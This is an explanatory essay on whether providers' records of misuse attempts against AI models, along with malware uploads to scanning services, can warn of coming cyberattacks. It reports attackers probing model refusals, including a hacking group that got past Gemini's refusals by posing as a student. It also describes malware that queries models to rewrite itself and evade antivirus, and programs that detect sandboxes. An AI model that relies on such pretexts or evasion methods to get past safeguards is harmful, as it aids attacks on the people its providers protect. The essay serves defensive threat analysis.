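# Can misuse attempts against AI providers serve as early warning of coming attacks?

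## What would count as an early warning

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run AI models on their own servers and let the public use them over the internet. These companies, called providers, can see what users send to the models. Some users are preparing a cyberattack or an act of violence. They may ask the model for help or test what it will refuse, and both leave a trace. Can these traces warn of an attack in time for somebody to stop it? Computer security offers a partial precedent. Malware writers have sometimes uploaded unfinished programs to scanning services such as VirusTotal, which check whether a file is malicious, and this let defenders see the programs ahead of time.

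In a hypothetical case, a man plans to get the passwords of a regional hospital's staff by phishing, which means sending people a message that tricks them into handing over something valuable. He has copied the hospital's login page, but the copy displays badly on phones, so he asks a chatbot to fix the code, and it does. A week later he emails the staff a link to the page, and eleven of them type in their passwords.

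For that week, the provider's servers held the code of the fake page, including the hospital's name. That may not count as a warning, because web developers send similar requests every day, the provider's staff may well never have read this one, and nobody at the hospital knew there was anything to ask about.

### What a provider sees

Besides a user's requests, a provider's records can include the model's answers, the files the user uploads, the email address and payment card behind the account, and the internet addresses the user connects from. When a model acts as an agent, running commands on the user's behalf through a program such as Anthropic's Claude Code, the provider also sees the commands and their results, because the model has to read each result before it chooses the next step. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study of accounts that Anthropic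 had banned, used the company's model to grade each attacker's technical skill from their prompts and use of tools.

Attackers can be careless with this material. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI phishing and scripting support* (2025) describes a group that reportedly sent phishing messages from the same email address it had used to register a ChatGPT account. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a similar slip in a propaganda operation. The operators hid their location because OpenAI does not offer its models in China, but they wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and uploaded a report stating their objectives.

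However, a provider sees only what happens on its own platform. It does not see the phishing email being sent, for example. Attackers also split their work across providers, so each company sees only part of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes an influence operator who used more than one company's model.

A misuse attempt is any request for help with harm that the provider forbids, whether or not the model grants it. Many attempts are real work on an attack, such as fixing a web page that the attacker plans to use. Others are probing, in which the user sends requests to learn what the provider's safeguards against misuse (refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans) will let through. Probing typically appears as a run of near-copies of a request that the model has already refused. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends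 watching for this pattern, and for sudden shifts from harmless questions to running code or trying to access sensitive data.

Using a model for a real attack exposes parts of that attack, such as a target's name or the text of a lure. Probing may reveal little more than a wish to get past the safeguards, since a prober can test with made-up material. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that sophisticated actors "continuously test our safeguards", but security researchers and bored teenagers probe too. A refused request alone is therefore weak evidence about what comes next.

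### The stages of an attack

An attack on an organisation's network usually begins with preparation, in which the attacker picks a target, gathers information about it, and builds or buys tools. The attacker then enters the network, for instance with a password that an employee typed into a fake page. From the first computer, the attacker moves to more valuable ones, collecting more passwords and hiding from security software. The last stage is theft or damage, such as copying data out, locking it for ransom or shutting machines down.

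Security teams describe these steps with a shared catalogue called ATT&CK, which MITRE (2026) calls a common language for defenders. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains it from observations of real attacks. A "tactic" is what the attacker is trying to achieve at a given moment, and a "technique" is a way of achieving it. The current version, dated 13 October 2026, has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for ordinary office and cloud networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month. Here are the 15 tactics, as MITRE names them, sorted into the four plain stages. The sorting is rough because attackers return to earlier stages and some aims, especially hiding, run through the whole attack.

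| Stage | ATT&CK tactics | The hospital attacker's version |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Reconnaissance, resource development | Lists staff addresses, repairs the fake login page |
| Entry | Initial access, execution | Logs in with a stolen password, runs a first program |
| Movement inside the network | Persistence, privilege escalation, stealth, defense impairment, credential access, discovery, lateral movement, command and control | Keeps a way back in, disables security software, gets from a clerk's computer to the patient database |
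| Theft or damage | Collection, exfiltration, impact | Gathers patient records, copies them out, locks the originals |

Older studies count 14 tactics. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April explain the difference: MITRE split "defense evasion" into stealth and defense impairment.

In March 2026 MITRE also created an entry for attackers who ask AI services to help them choose and research targets. *Query Public AI Services* (2026) includes the example of Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group that used language models to identify think tanks and experts worth phishing. Much of this happens "outside the visibility of the target organization", and MITRE suggests that defenders look for later stages instead, such as the break-in. The AI provider may be able to see the attacker earlier, before any phishing emails reach the target.

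### Four conditions for a warning

A trace on a provider's servers can work as a warning only if four conditions hold. The attacker has to use the provider's service before the harm occurs. Someone has to be able to tell the trace from ordinary use. The trace has to appear early enough to act on, and it has to reach a person who can act on it.

Many attackers do use an AI provider's models before they attack. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) places most of the misuse the company had found in an intermediate phase, after attackers had acquired basics such as email accounts and before they released finished malware or social media posts. Guru and colleagues used ATT&CK to classify 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Of those, 574 (69%) had used the model to develop capabilities, nearly always malware. Only 54 (6.5%) had used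 it for lateral movement, or getting from one computer to another inside a victim's network.

The figures cover only attackers whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail, so they cannot show what share of all attackers ever use an AI provider. That share is also hard to estimate from the attacks themselves. Lawfare points out that the US government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack depended on new AI capabilities or on conventional methods.

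Attackers can also avoid providers by running an open-weight model, which anybody can download, on their own machines. The security technologist Bruce Schneier expected in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2025) that threat actors would run their models locally by the following year, so providers would no longer see their activity. Anthropic was still disrupting suspected state-sponsored groups on its platform in 2026, so the prediction was too sweeping, but Anthropic's records would not show the activity of any attackers who did leave.

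Telling the trace from ordinary use is harder. The questions that OpenAI attributed to SweetSpecter, a suspected Chinese hacking group, included how people build internet-wide scanners and which content management systems are popular abroad. A student could have asked either question, but the same accounts also wanted help exploiting the infrastructure of a well-known car manufacturer, which is harder to explain as ordinary use. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) therefore gives more weight to patterns of behaviour over time than to any single exchange.

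Whether a trace comes early enough depends on its lead time, which is the time from when somebody could act on it to the first harm. In the hospital case, the lead time is a week if a person reads an alarm set off by the first request, but zero if the provider looks at the account only after the hospital complains. SweetSpecter was closer to the second situation, because OpenAI found the accounts after an outside source reported that the group was already emailing malware to OpenAI employees. Waiting for an attacker to get inside a network leaves very little time. Anthropic describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion collective, going from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

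Findings by Guru and colleagues suggest that the requests that best identify a dangerous attacker tend to come late, when the least time remains to respond. The most common tactics, including building tools, appeared about equally often among the most and least dangerous actors. Lateral movement was the strongest marker of danger. Accounts that used the model for it averaged 56.4 on a risk scale of 0 to 100, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, though part of that link is probably built in because the scale counts actual or potential harm. Someone who asks for help with lateral movement is usually already in the victim's network.

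The warning also has to reach someone. Cynthia Grabo, an American intelligence analyst, held in *Anticipating Surprise* (2002) that a warning does not exist until the analyst has conveyed it to the policymaker and the policymaker knows he has been warned. She was writing about governments, but the same standard applies to the hospital's security staff. A ban does not meet this standard, because it cuts off the attacker's access to the chatbot without informing the hospital, and the attacker may already have the repaired page.

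Providers do pass information on. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists sharing with governments and partners as the last of six steps in the team's work, done "when relevant". OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes its findings as particularly valuable when they reach the companies that host attackers' websites and the platforms that carry their posts. The essay *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, however, argues that providers share findings only when it suits them.

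### Three kinds of warning

Intelligence services have long separated warnings by how specific they are. The CIA's *Strategic Warning* defines tactical warning as identifying when, where and how an adversary will strike, and strategic warning as timely notice of important changes in the level or character of threats. In *Strategic Warning*, Davis distinguishes the two by purpose, with tactical warning serving to block a specific threat and strategic warning informing decisions about general preparedness. Traces of misuse on AI platforms often fall between the two, so it helps to distinguish three kinds.

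A warning of a particular attack identifies the target and, ideally, the time. Anthropic's investigation of an espionage actor that it links to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group, found more than 20 organisations in the actor's planning, reconnaissance and live operations. The finding would have been a warning for organisations the actor was still planning to attack, but the total also includes organisations whose mailboxes it had already copied.

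A warning about an actor or a tool shows defenders who is active and what they are using, but not whom they will attack. CyberAv3ngers, a group with reported ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, had earlier attacked industrial controllers at a water authority in Pennsylvania. Its members asked ChatGPT which industrial routers are common in Jordan and what the default passwords are for certain devices. These questions didn't reveal a specific victim or date. Still, OpenAI could identify products that earlier public reporting had not connected with the group, and owners of such devices can change the passwords.

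A trend warning concerns the whole population of attackers. Guru and colleagues found that the share of banned accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second. This may help a government or a large company decide where to spend money, but it would not help the hospital on a particular day.

The four conditions matter to different degrees for each kind of warning. A warning about an attack has to meet all four within days or hours. A warning about an actor can arrive months late and still be useful, as long as the actor keeps using the same tools. A warning about a trend can be reliable even if the provider misjudges many individual accounts, but not if the provider changes how it finds them. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain part of the rise they report. A provider could therefore miss nearly every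 individual attack and still give useful warnings about actors or trends.

### The optimistic case

In a 2025 SecurityWeek article, *Can AI Early Warning Systems Reboot the Threat Intel Industry?*, the journalist Ryan Naraine made the optimistic case that Microsoft, Google and OpenAI were becoming early-warning systems, able to track malicious users, sometimes down to the individual, before they launched their campaigns. He wrote that the firms that sell information about attackers had struggled with stale data, little sharing and high costs. If hackers develop a phishing scheme on ChatGPT or Gemini, the provider can flag the requests as they come in and help defenders set traps. It can also see how separate campaigns connect and which tools recur, which a single victim never sees.

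The examples came from the companies' disclosures. Google had caught Iranian groups using Gemini to explore vulnerabilities and phishing techniques, and North Korean operatives using it to draft cover letters to get their IT workers hired by Western firms. Microsoft had seen a Russian military hacking group researching satellite and radar technology. Naraine added that the big platforms already see more malicious signals in a day than any one security vendor sees in a year, but he gave no figures.

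The article itself raises several doubts. Some groups prefer open models on private servers, where no provider can monitor them, though Naraine thought the stronger online models would be hard to resist. Attackers might evade detection by corrupting the data it relies on. Policing who may use a model, and for what, leaves legal and ethical questions open. Threat actors may also adapt faster than industry and governments can organise.

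Those doubts mostly concern whether attackers will stay visible. A more immediate weakness is that the examples show providers catching attackers at work, but don't show a named target receiving notice and stopping an attack. They are good evidence that attackers use AI providers' services, and fair evidence for warnings about actors. One of Naraine's success stories, OpenAI's discovery of Iranian hackers planning attacks on industrial systems, is the CyberAv3ngers case, and OpenAI's investigators found those accounts through a tip from outside the company.

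## How malware authors gave themselves away on scanning services

Antivirus products block many malicious programs, so a malware author wants to know before an attack whether a new program will get through. Testing it privately means installing dozens of products. VirusTotal, which Google owns, checks an uploaded file against dozens of them for free and shows which ones flag it. If some do, the author can change the code and upload it again. Engadget's *Hackers are using Google's antivirus tool to test their attacks* (2014) reports that hacking teams used the site as a debugging tool, and that some used it to make old malware dangerous again.

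Another kind of scanning service, the sandbox, runs the uploaded program on an isolated system and records what it does, such as which internet addresses it contacts. In *Needles in a Haystack*, a 2015 study of a public sandbox called Anubis, Graziano, Canali and colleagues write that some criminals may use a sandbox because they are curious about how it works. Others may want to break out of it and attack other machines, or to check that their malware can recognise a sandbox and shut itself down there.

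A malware author who uploads a file to a scanning service gets a free test but leaves the service with a copy of the file and a record of who sent it. An AI provider is in a similar position, though the scanning service has the advantage of holding the program itself, which an analyst can run and take apart, while a provider may hold only questions and fragments of code.

### What an upload reveals

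A program file usually contains the time it was compiled, or turned from written code into a program that runs. Someone who uploads a file seconds after that time is very probably its author. One Anubis user compiled three versions of a trojan (malware disguised as something harmless) within 15 minutes and uploaded each one less than a minute after compiling it. Authors can fake the compile time, but Graziano and colleagues found that they rarely did.

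A file can also contain a folder name from the author's computer that includes a user name. FireEye's *TRITON Attribution* (2018) describes the security company's investigation of a break-in that affected industrial control systems at a critical infrastructure site. Its analysts found an unusual user name in a file that somebody had tested beforehand, and the name led them to a person in Moscow whose old social media profile mentioned a professorship at a Russian government research institute.

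Anubis also recorded the sender's internet address and browser language with each upload, and an email address if the sender chose to give one. When the same person later uploads a slightly different file, an analyst can compare the two and see what the author is working on.

The most revealing trace appears when a program running in the sandbox connects to the address that uploaded it. This can happen because much malware reports to a computer the attacker controls, and an author who is only testing may use the machine he uploaded from.

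### Finding the authors among 32 million files

These traces are easy to read once an analyst has the right file, but Anubis had received more than 32 million files, mostly from companies and researchers that submitted them in bulk. Graziano and colleagues wanted to know whether a computer could pick out the malware authors automatically.

The researchers kept a file only if an individual had uploaded it by hand and nobody had yet seen it in use. They checked the second condition against VirusTotal's records and data from more than a hundred million computers running software from Symantec, an antivirus company. They also dropped "packed" programs, whose code is compressed or scrambled, because they could not have checked the results by reading the code.

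| Filtering step | Files left |
|---|---|
| Everything in the Anubis collection | 32,294,094 |
| Sent by ordinary users, not bulk submitters | 6,660,022 |
| Not already part of a bulk submission | 522,699 |
| Not already known to Symantec | 420,750 |
| Not already known to VirusTotal | 214,321 |
| Proper executable programs | 184,548 |
| Not packed | 121,856 |

The filters removed more than 99% of the files, probably including some that malware authors had submitted. For example, they would have excluded anyone who tested a program on VirusTotal before testing it on Anubis.

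A file that nobody has seen before may still be an automatically generated variant of old malware, so the researchers looked for at least two versions that showed an author's changes. They compared all the files uploaded within the same seven days, using a tool that scores the similarity of two files from 0 to 100, and grouped those that scored above 70. Then they moved the seven-day window forward by one day and repeated the comparison. If file A resembled B in one window and B resembled C in the next, all three went into the same group, so a group could include files from months of work on one project. This produced 5,972 groups, with an average of 4.5 files each.

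An expert read the code in 157 of the clusters and judged that 66 showed somebody developing a program and 91 did not. The researchers used these examples to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort new cases. The most useful clues included connections back to the uploader, similar file names, the amount of code that two versions shared, and compile times. VirusTotal's verdicts on the files did not improve the results. The classifier could identify authors by how they worked, whether or not antivirus products flagged their files. OpenAI's preference for patterns of behaviour over single exchanges rests on a similar idea.

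The researchers divided the labelled clusters into ten parts, trained the classifier on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. The classifier flagged 97.4% of the real development clusters and mistakenly flagged 3.7% of the others (the false positive rate). There were only 91 of these other clusters, so 3.7% is about three mistakes, and a single split into training and test data gave a false positive rate of 11.1%. The researchers had tuned the classifier to miss few malware authors, since they expected a human analyst to check every alarm.

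Over six years of uploads, the classifier flagged 3,038 of the clusters, an average of about 1.4 a day. Graziano and colleagues estimated that a working system would raise somewhat more, two to three alerts a day. They checked 20 of the flagged clusters at random and found no mistakes. This suggests good precision (the share of flagged cases that are real), but with so small a sample, as many as one in seven alarms could still have been false.

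That workload was small enough for one or two analysts, largely because the filters had removed nearly everything before the classifier ran. An AI provider has no obvious equivalent of Symantec's records for deciding which requests it can safely ignore. It would also have far more harmless users to check, so even a low false positive rate would produce many false alarms.

The programs under development were not always attack tools. Antivirus products recognised malware in 1,474 of the flagged clusters, including 1,082 trojans and 45 botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Many of the other clusters contained probes, small programs that only collect information about the sandbox and send it out. Like attempts to probe AI safeguards, these probes reveal little about any target.

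Symantec later found 228 of the files on its customers' computers, an average of 135 days after someone uploaded them to Anubis. Some turned up on more than 1,000 computers in 13 countries. This is the study's best evidence for early warning, because a public service held malware months before an antivirus company saw it in use. But the average lead time was probably at most 135 days, because Symantec could count a file only once its software detected it on a customer's computer, and by then the malware may already have infected other people's computers.

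### A trojan that called home

One cluster contained five files that arrived within a few hours from two internet addresses in the same area. The first four, written in the programming language Delphi, shared 169 of 172 functions on average. The author was adjusting the part that inserts the malware's code into another running program.

The fifth file was written in a different language, Visual Basic, and most of its features looked unrelated, but it contained the whole fourth program. The author had finished the malware and wrapped it in a "dropper", a program that carries malware onto the victim's computer and starts it. Graziano and colleagues collected VirusTotal's scan results months or even years after the uploads. Even then, none of the antivirus products flagged the first four files as malicious, while 37 of 50 flagged the dropper.

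When the sandbox ran the malware, it looked up a domain name and received the address of the machine that had uploaded the file. One of the files also contained the author's user name. These two clues would have given an investigator a good chance of finding the author before the trojan reached anyone else.

Connections of this kind appeared in 1,817 other clusters. Most of those contained trojans built with ready-made kits such as Poison Ivy, which suggests that the people who exposed themselves most clearly were mainly beginners. One exception was Xtremerat, a kit that appeared in 28 clusters and that attackers had also used against carefully chosen targets.

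### Famous malware that went unrecognised

Sophisticated malware reached Anubis too. Graziano and colleagues collected 1,271 file fingerprints, or hashes, from twelve well-known campaigns, mostly espionage. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so anyone can use it to search a collection for an exact copy. Anubis had received at least one file from every campaign before the campaign became public, but the researchers wrote that "no one paid attention to those files until it was too late." The time between submission and public disclosure was one month for Stuxnet, eight for Red October and 44 for Regin.

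Graziano and colleagues warn against concluding that the world's best hackers had been testing their work in public. All the files were already in use somewhere when they reached the sandbox, so the uploads do not show the malware being developed. Several came from large American universities, perhaps through automatic monitoring of their networks. Others came from home internet connections, and the researchers knew little about who had sent them. The result is therefore better evidence of how long a service can hold an important file without recognising it than of malware authors exposing themselves.

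Graziano later ran a similar search at Talos, the security research group of the technology company Cisco. Files from ten campaigns had been in Talos's collection for an average of 458 days before anyone publicly connected them with those campaigns. Yet Cisco had already marked most of them as malicious, under generic names such as "Win.Trojan.Agent". Eight files from three of the campaigns also turned up on customers' computers, and Cisco's software flagged six of them as malicious the first time they appeared. Blocking a file protects a customer from that file even if the customer doesn't know who sent it. But a customer who sees only a generic name doesn't learn that the trojan belongs to a spying operation, and so may not look for other intruders.

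Graziano also tried to work out who had uploaded such files to VirusTotal before the campaigns became public. The service's paying users can see a code for each uploader, the country and the upload method, but no name. He thought the uploaders could be either the attackers or security researchers looking for information. The uploaders behind seven of the ten codes he listed had submitted files from more than one campaign, which fits a researcher or a security company better than a malware author.

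### Following the same groups over time

Brandon Dixon, an independent security researcher, had more success by following particular groups. He spent years studying the records attached to VirusTotal uploads and wrote an algorithm to find patterns in them. Security Affairs' *Analyze VirusTotal Metadata to profile hackers*, which draws on reporting by *Wired*, names two of these groups. One was Comment Crew, which the security company Mandiant had linked to the Chinese military. The other was NetTraveler, which had targeted more than 350 prominent victims in 40 countries and which researchers believe operates from China. Dixon also followed a team that appeared to be based in Iran.

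Over three months, Dixon watched Comment Crew rewrite every line of its malware's installation routine. At one point the hackers broke their own trojan. As they worked, fewer and fewer antivirus products detected the code. Dixon could sometimes predict when an attack might begin. He could later tell that it had begun when a victim found the same code on a computer and uploaded it to VirusTotal.

This comes close to what an early-warning system would have to do. But Security Affairs does not say how many predictions Dixon made or how many were wrong, and it describes no victim he warned in time. He also learned more from the uploads about when a group would attack than about who its targets would be. He could follow only groups that left a recognisable trail, and Engadget noted that others hid their tracks better.

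SecurityWeek's *Researchers Analyzed How the Iran-linked “OilRig” Hacking Group Tests Malicious Documents* reports that even after the publicity, OilRig, an espionage group with suspected ties to the Iranian government, was testing on public scanners in August 2018. The group began uploading test documents six days before it attacked a Middle Eastern government, and it uploaded 11 in all. On average, it tested a document 33 seconds after creating it. It made the real document less than eight hours after the last test document and emailed it to the victim within 20 minutes of finishing it.

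Even with six days to warn a government, defenders could not have caught the real document by searching for the 11 fingerprints of the test files or adding them to a blocklist, because the tests were Excel spreadsheets and the real document was a Word file. Analysts at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, later found that the tests and the Word file shared much of their macro, a small program inside the document, and that parts of it were disguised in the same way. A defender who had studied the tests closely might therefore have written a rule to catch the Word file.

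The hackers in the industrial case that FireEye investigated also tested their tools repeatedly. One user had been active since at least 2013 in a malware testing environment, which FireEye does not name. In 2014 this user modified a networking tool until fewer antivirus products caught it. In 2017 the user retested the least-detected version, and the hackers used it inside the victim's network less than a week later. Another time, when the hackers had trouble running a tool on several of the victim's computers, somebody tested a customised version, and the hackers tried the tool again the next day. FireEye pieced this together while investigating the break-in. Someone watching the tests at the time would have learned of an attack already under way, perhaps in time to limit the damage.

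### Scanners that promise to share nothing

Graziano and colleagues expected that publishing their method would drive some malware authors to private scanners, which already existed. Police and security companies call these scanners counter-antivirus services. Like VirusTotal, they check a file against many antivirus products, but they promise not to share it with the companies that make those products.

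The largest counter antivirus service was Scan4You, which two men in Latvia ran for paying customers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*, legitimate scanning services share data about uploads with the antivirus industry and tell their users so, whereas Scan4You promised anonymity. One customer used it to test malware that thieves then used to steal about 40 million payment card numbers from shops across the United States. The intrusion cost one retailer about $292 million. The developer of Citadel, malware that infected more than 11 million computers, built Scan4You's checks into his toolkit so that his customers could test their versions without visiting the site.

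Recorded Future, a company that sells information about cyber threats, collected file fingerprints from no-distribute scanners between 1 January and 18 May 2018 and looked for them on the scanners that do share files. It found 25% of them there and had no record of the other 75%. Its report, *Uncover Unseen Malware Samples With No Distribute Scanners*, is the source of the common claim that three quarters of the files on no-distribute scanners never reach a shared service.

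The 75% figure is weaker than it sounds. Recorded Future got its fingerprints from scan results that people had posted on criminal forums and similar sites, often to convince buyers that antivirus products would miss their malware. Files that an author tested but never advertised would not be in the sample. Recorded Future also points out that some kits produce a file with a new fingerprint each time the user changes the address the file reports to, so part of the 75% may consist of trivial variants. Of the files that appeared in both places, 55% appeared on the public services first.

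The forum posts could still give some warning. A seller called kent9876 advertised Goldig Miner, which secretly uses a victim's computer to produce cryptocurrency, and linked to its scan results as proof of quality. The miner's files appeared on two of the private scanners on 1 March 2018 and on the public ones on 11 April. A company that had loaded those files' fingerprints into its security system would have had almost six weeks' head start on anyone relying on the public scanners.

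Scan4You also leaked information, apparently through an oversight by its operators. Trend Micro's *Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Operators Convicted* explains that the site had stopped Trend Micro's antivirus software from reporting scanned files back to the company. But Scan4You also let customers check whether security companies had blacklisted a domain name or internet address, and these checks sent queries to Trend Micro's servers. Malware authors usually ran them just before a new campaign. From 2012, Trend Micro could see these queries, and in many cases it blocked the domains before the criminals could use them.

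This is the clearest case here of a signal from testing stopping an attack, or at least one route for it. The checks came immediately before use and contained an indicator, a trace such as a domain name that defenders can search for or block. They also went directly to Trend Micro, which could block the domain for all its customers without knowing who the attacker or the victim was. Trend Micro does not say how many attacks it prevented this way, and some of the criminals presumably registered another domain and carried on.

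Police have repeatedly shut such services down. Scan4You went offline in May 2017 after its two operators were arrested, and one of them, Ruslans Bondars, later received a 14-year sentence. Trend Micro expected Scan4You's customers to move to VirusCheckMate, the only major rival still online, but saw no significant growth in checks from that service. It concluded that most of the customers had stopped using public counter-antivirus services. They may have given up testing, or started testing on their own machines, where no company could see them.

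In a larger operation on 27 May 2025, American authorities working with the Dutch and Finnish police seized four domains and a server that offered counter-antivirus checks and tools for disguising malware. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*, investigators had made undercover purchases from the sites and linked email addresses and other data to known ransomware groups, which lock victims' files and demand payment. The Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* identifies the main target as AVCheck, one of the largest services of its kind. The Dutch police also put up a fake login page to confront and warn AVCheck's users.

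*Operation Endgame* (Pandagle, 2025) reports that police obtained AVCheck's user database, including email addresses and payment details. A service that doesn't share its customers' files with antivirus companies may therefore still have customer records that police can find. These records can help identify suspects, but police usually get them too late to warn the people those suspects have already attacked.

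### When an early sample misleads

Someone who finds a sample early on a public service may still misjudge it. In August 2025 the security company ESET found a program on VirusTotal with versions for Windows and Linux. It used a locally run open-weight model from OpenAI to write malicious code on the spot, and could search a computer, copy selected files out and encrypt them. ESET (2025) named it PromptLock and announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware, though the company had not seen it in any attack and thought it was either a demonstration or unfinished.

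PromptLock was a research prototype from New York University. The team uploaded it to VirusTotal during final testing, team member Md Raz told CyberScoop (*NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed 'PromptLock'*). ESET knew only that the uploader was in the United States. The major antivirus products had missed the program, so the upload gave defenders early notice of a technique that criminals might copy. As a warning of a particular attack, it was a false alarm, but defenders could not have learned this from the file because the researchers had deliberately built working ransomware. ESET added the correction to its report on 3 September.

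Analysts can also make the opposite mistake of seeing a real threat but misreading who is behind it. In December 2025, Check Point Research, the research arm of an Israeli security company, found a few unfamiliar Linux programs that seemed to come straight from a developer's working environment. They belonged to VoidLink, a toolkit for controlling hacked cloud servers. It had more than 30 add-ons and was so polished that the analysts first thought a team had spent many months building it.

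Internal files that the developer had left exposed changed researchers' understanding of the toolkit. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) concludes that AI wrote almost all of it, probably under the direction of one person. According to Security Boulevard's *VoidLink Represents the Future of AI-Developed Malware* (2026), the work began in late November 2025 with TRAE SOLO, an AI coding assistant. The project plan allowed for 30 weeks, but by 4 December, about a week in, the toolkit had more than 88,000 lines of code.

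If other malware authors can work at that speed, the time between a first test and finished malware will shrink, and scanning services will have less chance to notice successive versions. VirusTotal received a compiled copy of VoidLink, but the provider of the coding assistant's models may have been able to see the project from its first day, including the developer's instructions, which a compiled program does not contain.

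## What attackers reveal when they use or test an AI model

A malware author who uses a scanning service has to upload the program itself, while someone who asks an AI model for help shares whatever the model needs for the task. That may be a single question or a whole folder of code, often with an explanation of what the work is for.

| | File uploaded to a scanning service | Requests to an AI model |
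|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Not stated, but an analyst can run the file and watch what it does | Often stated, sometimes falsely |
| Targets | Rarely named | Sometimes named, with email addresses or job titles |
| Infrastructure | Addresses the program contacts when it runs | Addresses in code the user pastes in |
| Identity data | Sender's internet address, sometimes a user name or email address | Email address, payment card, internet addresses, language |
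| Successive attempts | Versions of the same program | Rewordings, corrections and next steps |
| What the attacker gets | A test result | Research, advice or working code, unless the model refuses |

HONESTCUE, a program that downloads and starts other malware, left traces both on VirusTotal and in its requests to Google's model Gemini. The February *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from the Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, reports that a single submitter uploaded samples to VirusTotal that differed by small changes. The team therefore suspected one person or a small group, possibly testing the samples against antivirus products. When HONESTCUE ran, it sent Gemini a fixed request for a short program that downloads a file and opens it. The team thought that anyone who saw only this request would be unlikely to consider it malicious. Someone writing an ordinary software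 installer might ask for the same thing.

An uploaded file has another advantage over a prompt as evidence, because the attacker may later use the same file in an attack. That is why Symantec could find programs from the Anubis sandbox on its customers' computers. A prompt never reaches the victim, so to connect it with an attack, an investigator needs something that appears in both, such as a domain name, a target's email address or a distinctive piece of code.

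### Purpose and targets

Some users tell the model what they are doing. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that a person associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user also asked for help editing status reports on other covert operations. OpenAI concluded from the evidence that Chinese law enforcement was running a large, sustained effort to suppress dissent. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another group of propagandists who had ChatGPT polish work reports that revealed their security precautions.

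These people used the model for office paperwork and had little reason to lie, but hackers often do. APT31, a Chinese group, posed as a security researcher trying out a new tool and had Gemini analyse ways to break into specific targets in the United States. Its requests still included the targets, although the cover story was worthless as evidence.

Code can also show a purpose that the user never states. APT27, another Chinese group, used Gemini to speed up work on a program for managing a fleet of devices. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) explains that one setting sent traffic through three devices in a row, whereas an ordinary VPN, a service that hides a user's location, typically uses one. The program also supported home routers and mobile Wi-Fi devices. Google's analysts concluded that APT27 was probably building a network of relays to hide where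 its attacks came from.

Prompts tend to reveal more about targets than malware samples do, because attackers use AI models for research as well as programming. UNC6418, a group that Google has not identified, used Gemini to look for account credentials and email addresses. Shortly afterwards, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw it send phishing messages to all of those accounts, in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. The group had in effect given Google its target list before the phishing began. Google disabled the group's accounts, but its report does not mention warning the people on the list or give the number of days it would have had to do so.

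Temp.HEX, a Chinese group, revealed its targets less precisely. It used Gemini and other AI tools to compile details about particular people, including some in Pakistan. Google did not see the group attack those people, but the group's campaign soon included similar targets in Pakistan. Someone who knew about the research could have warned organisations of that type, but not the specific people who were later targeted.

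In the most specific request in Google's 2026 reports, an attacker asked for the exact make and model of a high-value target's computer and for photographs of the target using it. Google Threat Intelligence Group notes that attackers often collect such details before building an attack for a particular machine.

### An Iranian group pastes in its control server

TEMP.Zagros, an Iranian state hacking group also known as MuddyWater, breaks into organisations with phishing emails, often sent from hijacked corporate accounts. It used to rely on publicly available hacking tools. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes how the group began to write its own malware and used Gemini for the research. When Gemini refused some requests, the group claimed to be a student finishing a university project or someone writing a paper on cybersecurity.

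The group also asked Gemini for help with a script it already had. The script waited for encrypted messages, decrypted them and carried out the commands inside, including file transfers. The code contained the real encryption key and the real domain name of the group's command-and-control server, the computer from which attackers send orders to infected machines.

A company that learns of a control domain can block it and search its network records for computers that have contacted it, which are probably infected. The key might let investigators read any of the group's traffic they have recorded. Google's analysts write that the mistake helped them disrupt the wider campaign and gave them a direct view of the group's methods. They do not say how many victims there were, or whether the discovery stopped any attack before it began.

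This kind of mistake is easy to make when debugging, because a model can only repair code it can read, and an attacker who wants to hide the real addresses and keys has to find and replace all of them first. The trojan author on Anubis whose test program contacted his own machine was similarly careless.

Some malware sends prompts by itself, which exposes it to the provider for as long as it runs. PROMPTFLUX, an unfinished program that Google found in June 2025, prompts Gemini to rewrite its code so that antivirus products won't recognise it. It connects to Gemini with an API key, a kind of password for programs, that its author wrote into the code. A provider can trace such a key to an account and disable it. PROMPTSPY, which infects Android phones, sends Gemini a description of the victim's screen and gets back instructions on where to tap. This gives the provider information about a victim,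 but only after the phone is infected. PROMPTSPY's operators can also replace a disabled key remotely.

### Identity and repeated attempts

An account record can point to the wrong person, even though it seems to identify its user better than an anonymous upload does. APT28, a Russian state group, used malware in Ukraine that queried a model hosted by Hugging Face for commands to copy a victim's documents. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the malware probably used stolen access tokens. If so, the account details would lead to another victim. Other attackers use disposable accounts. UNC6201, a Chinese group, tried out a script that purportedly registers premium accounts automatically, passes the text-message check and immediately cancels the subscription.

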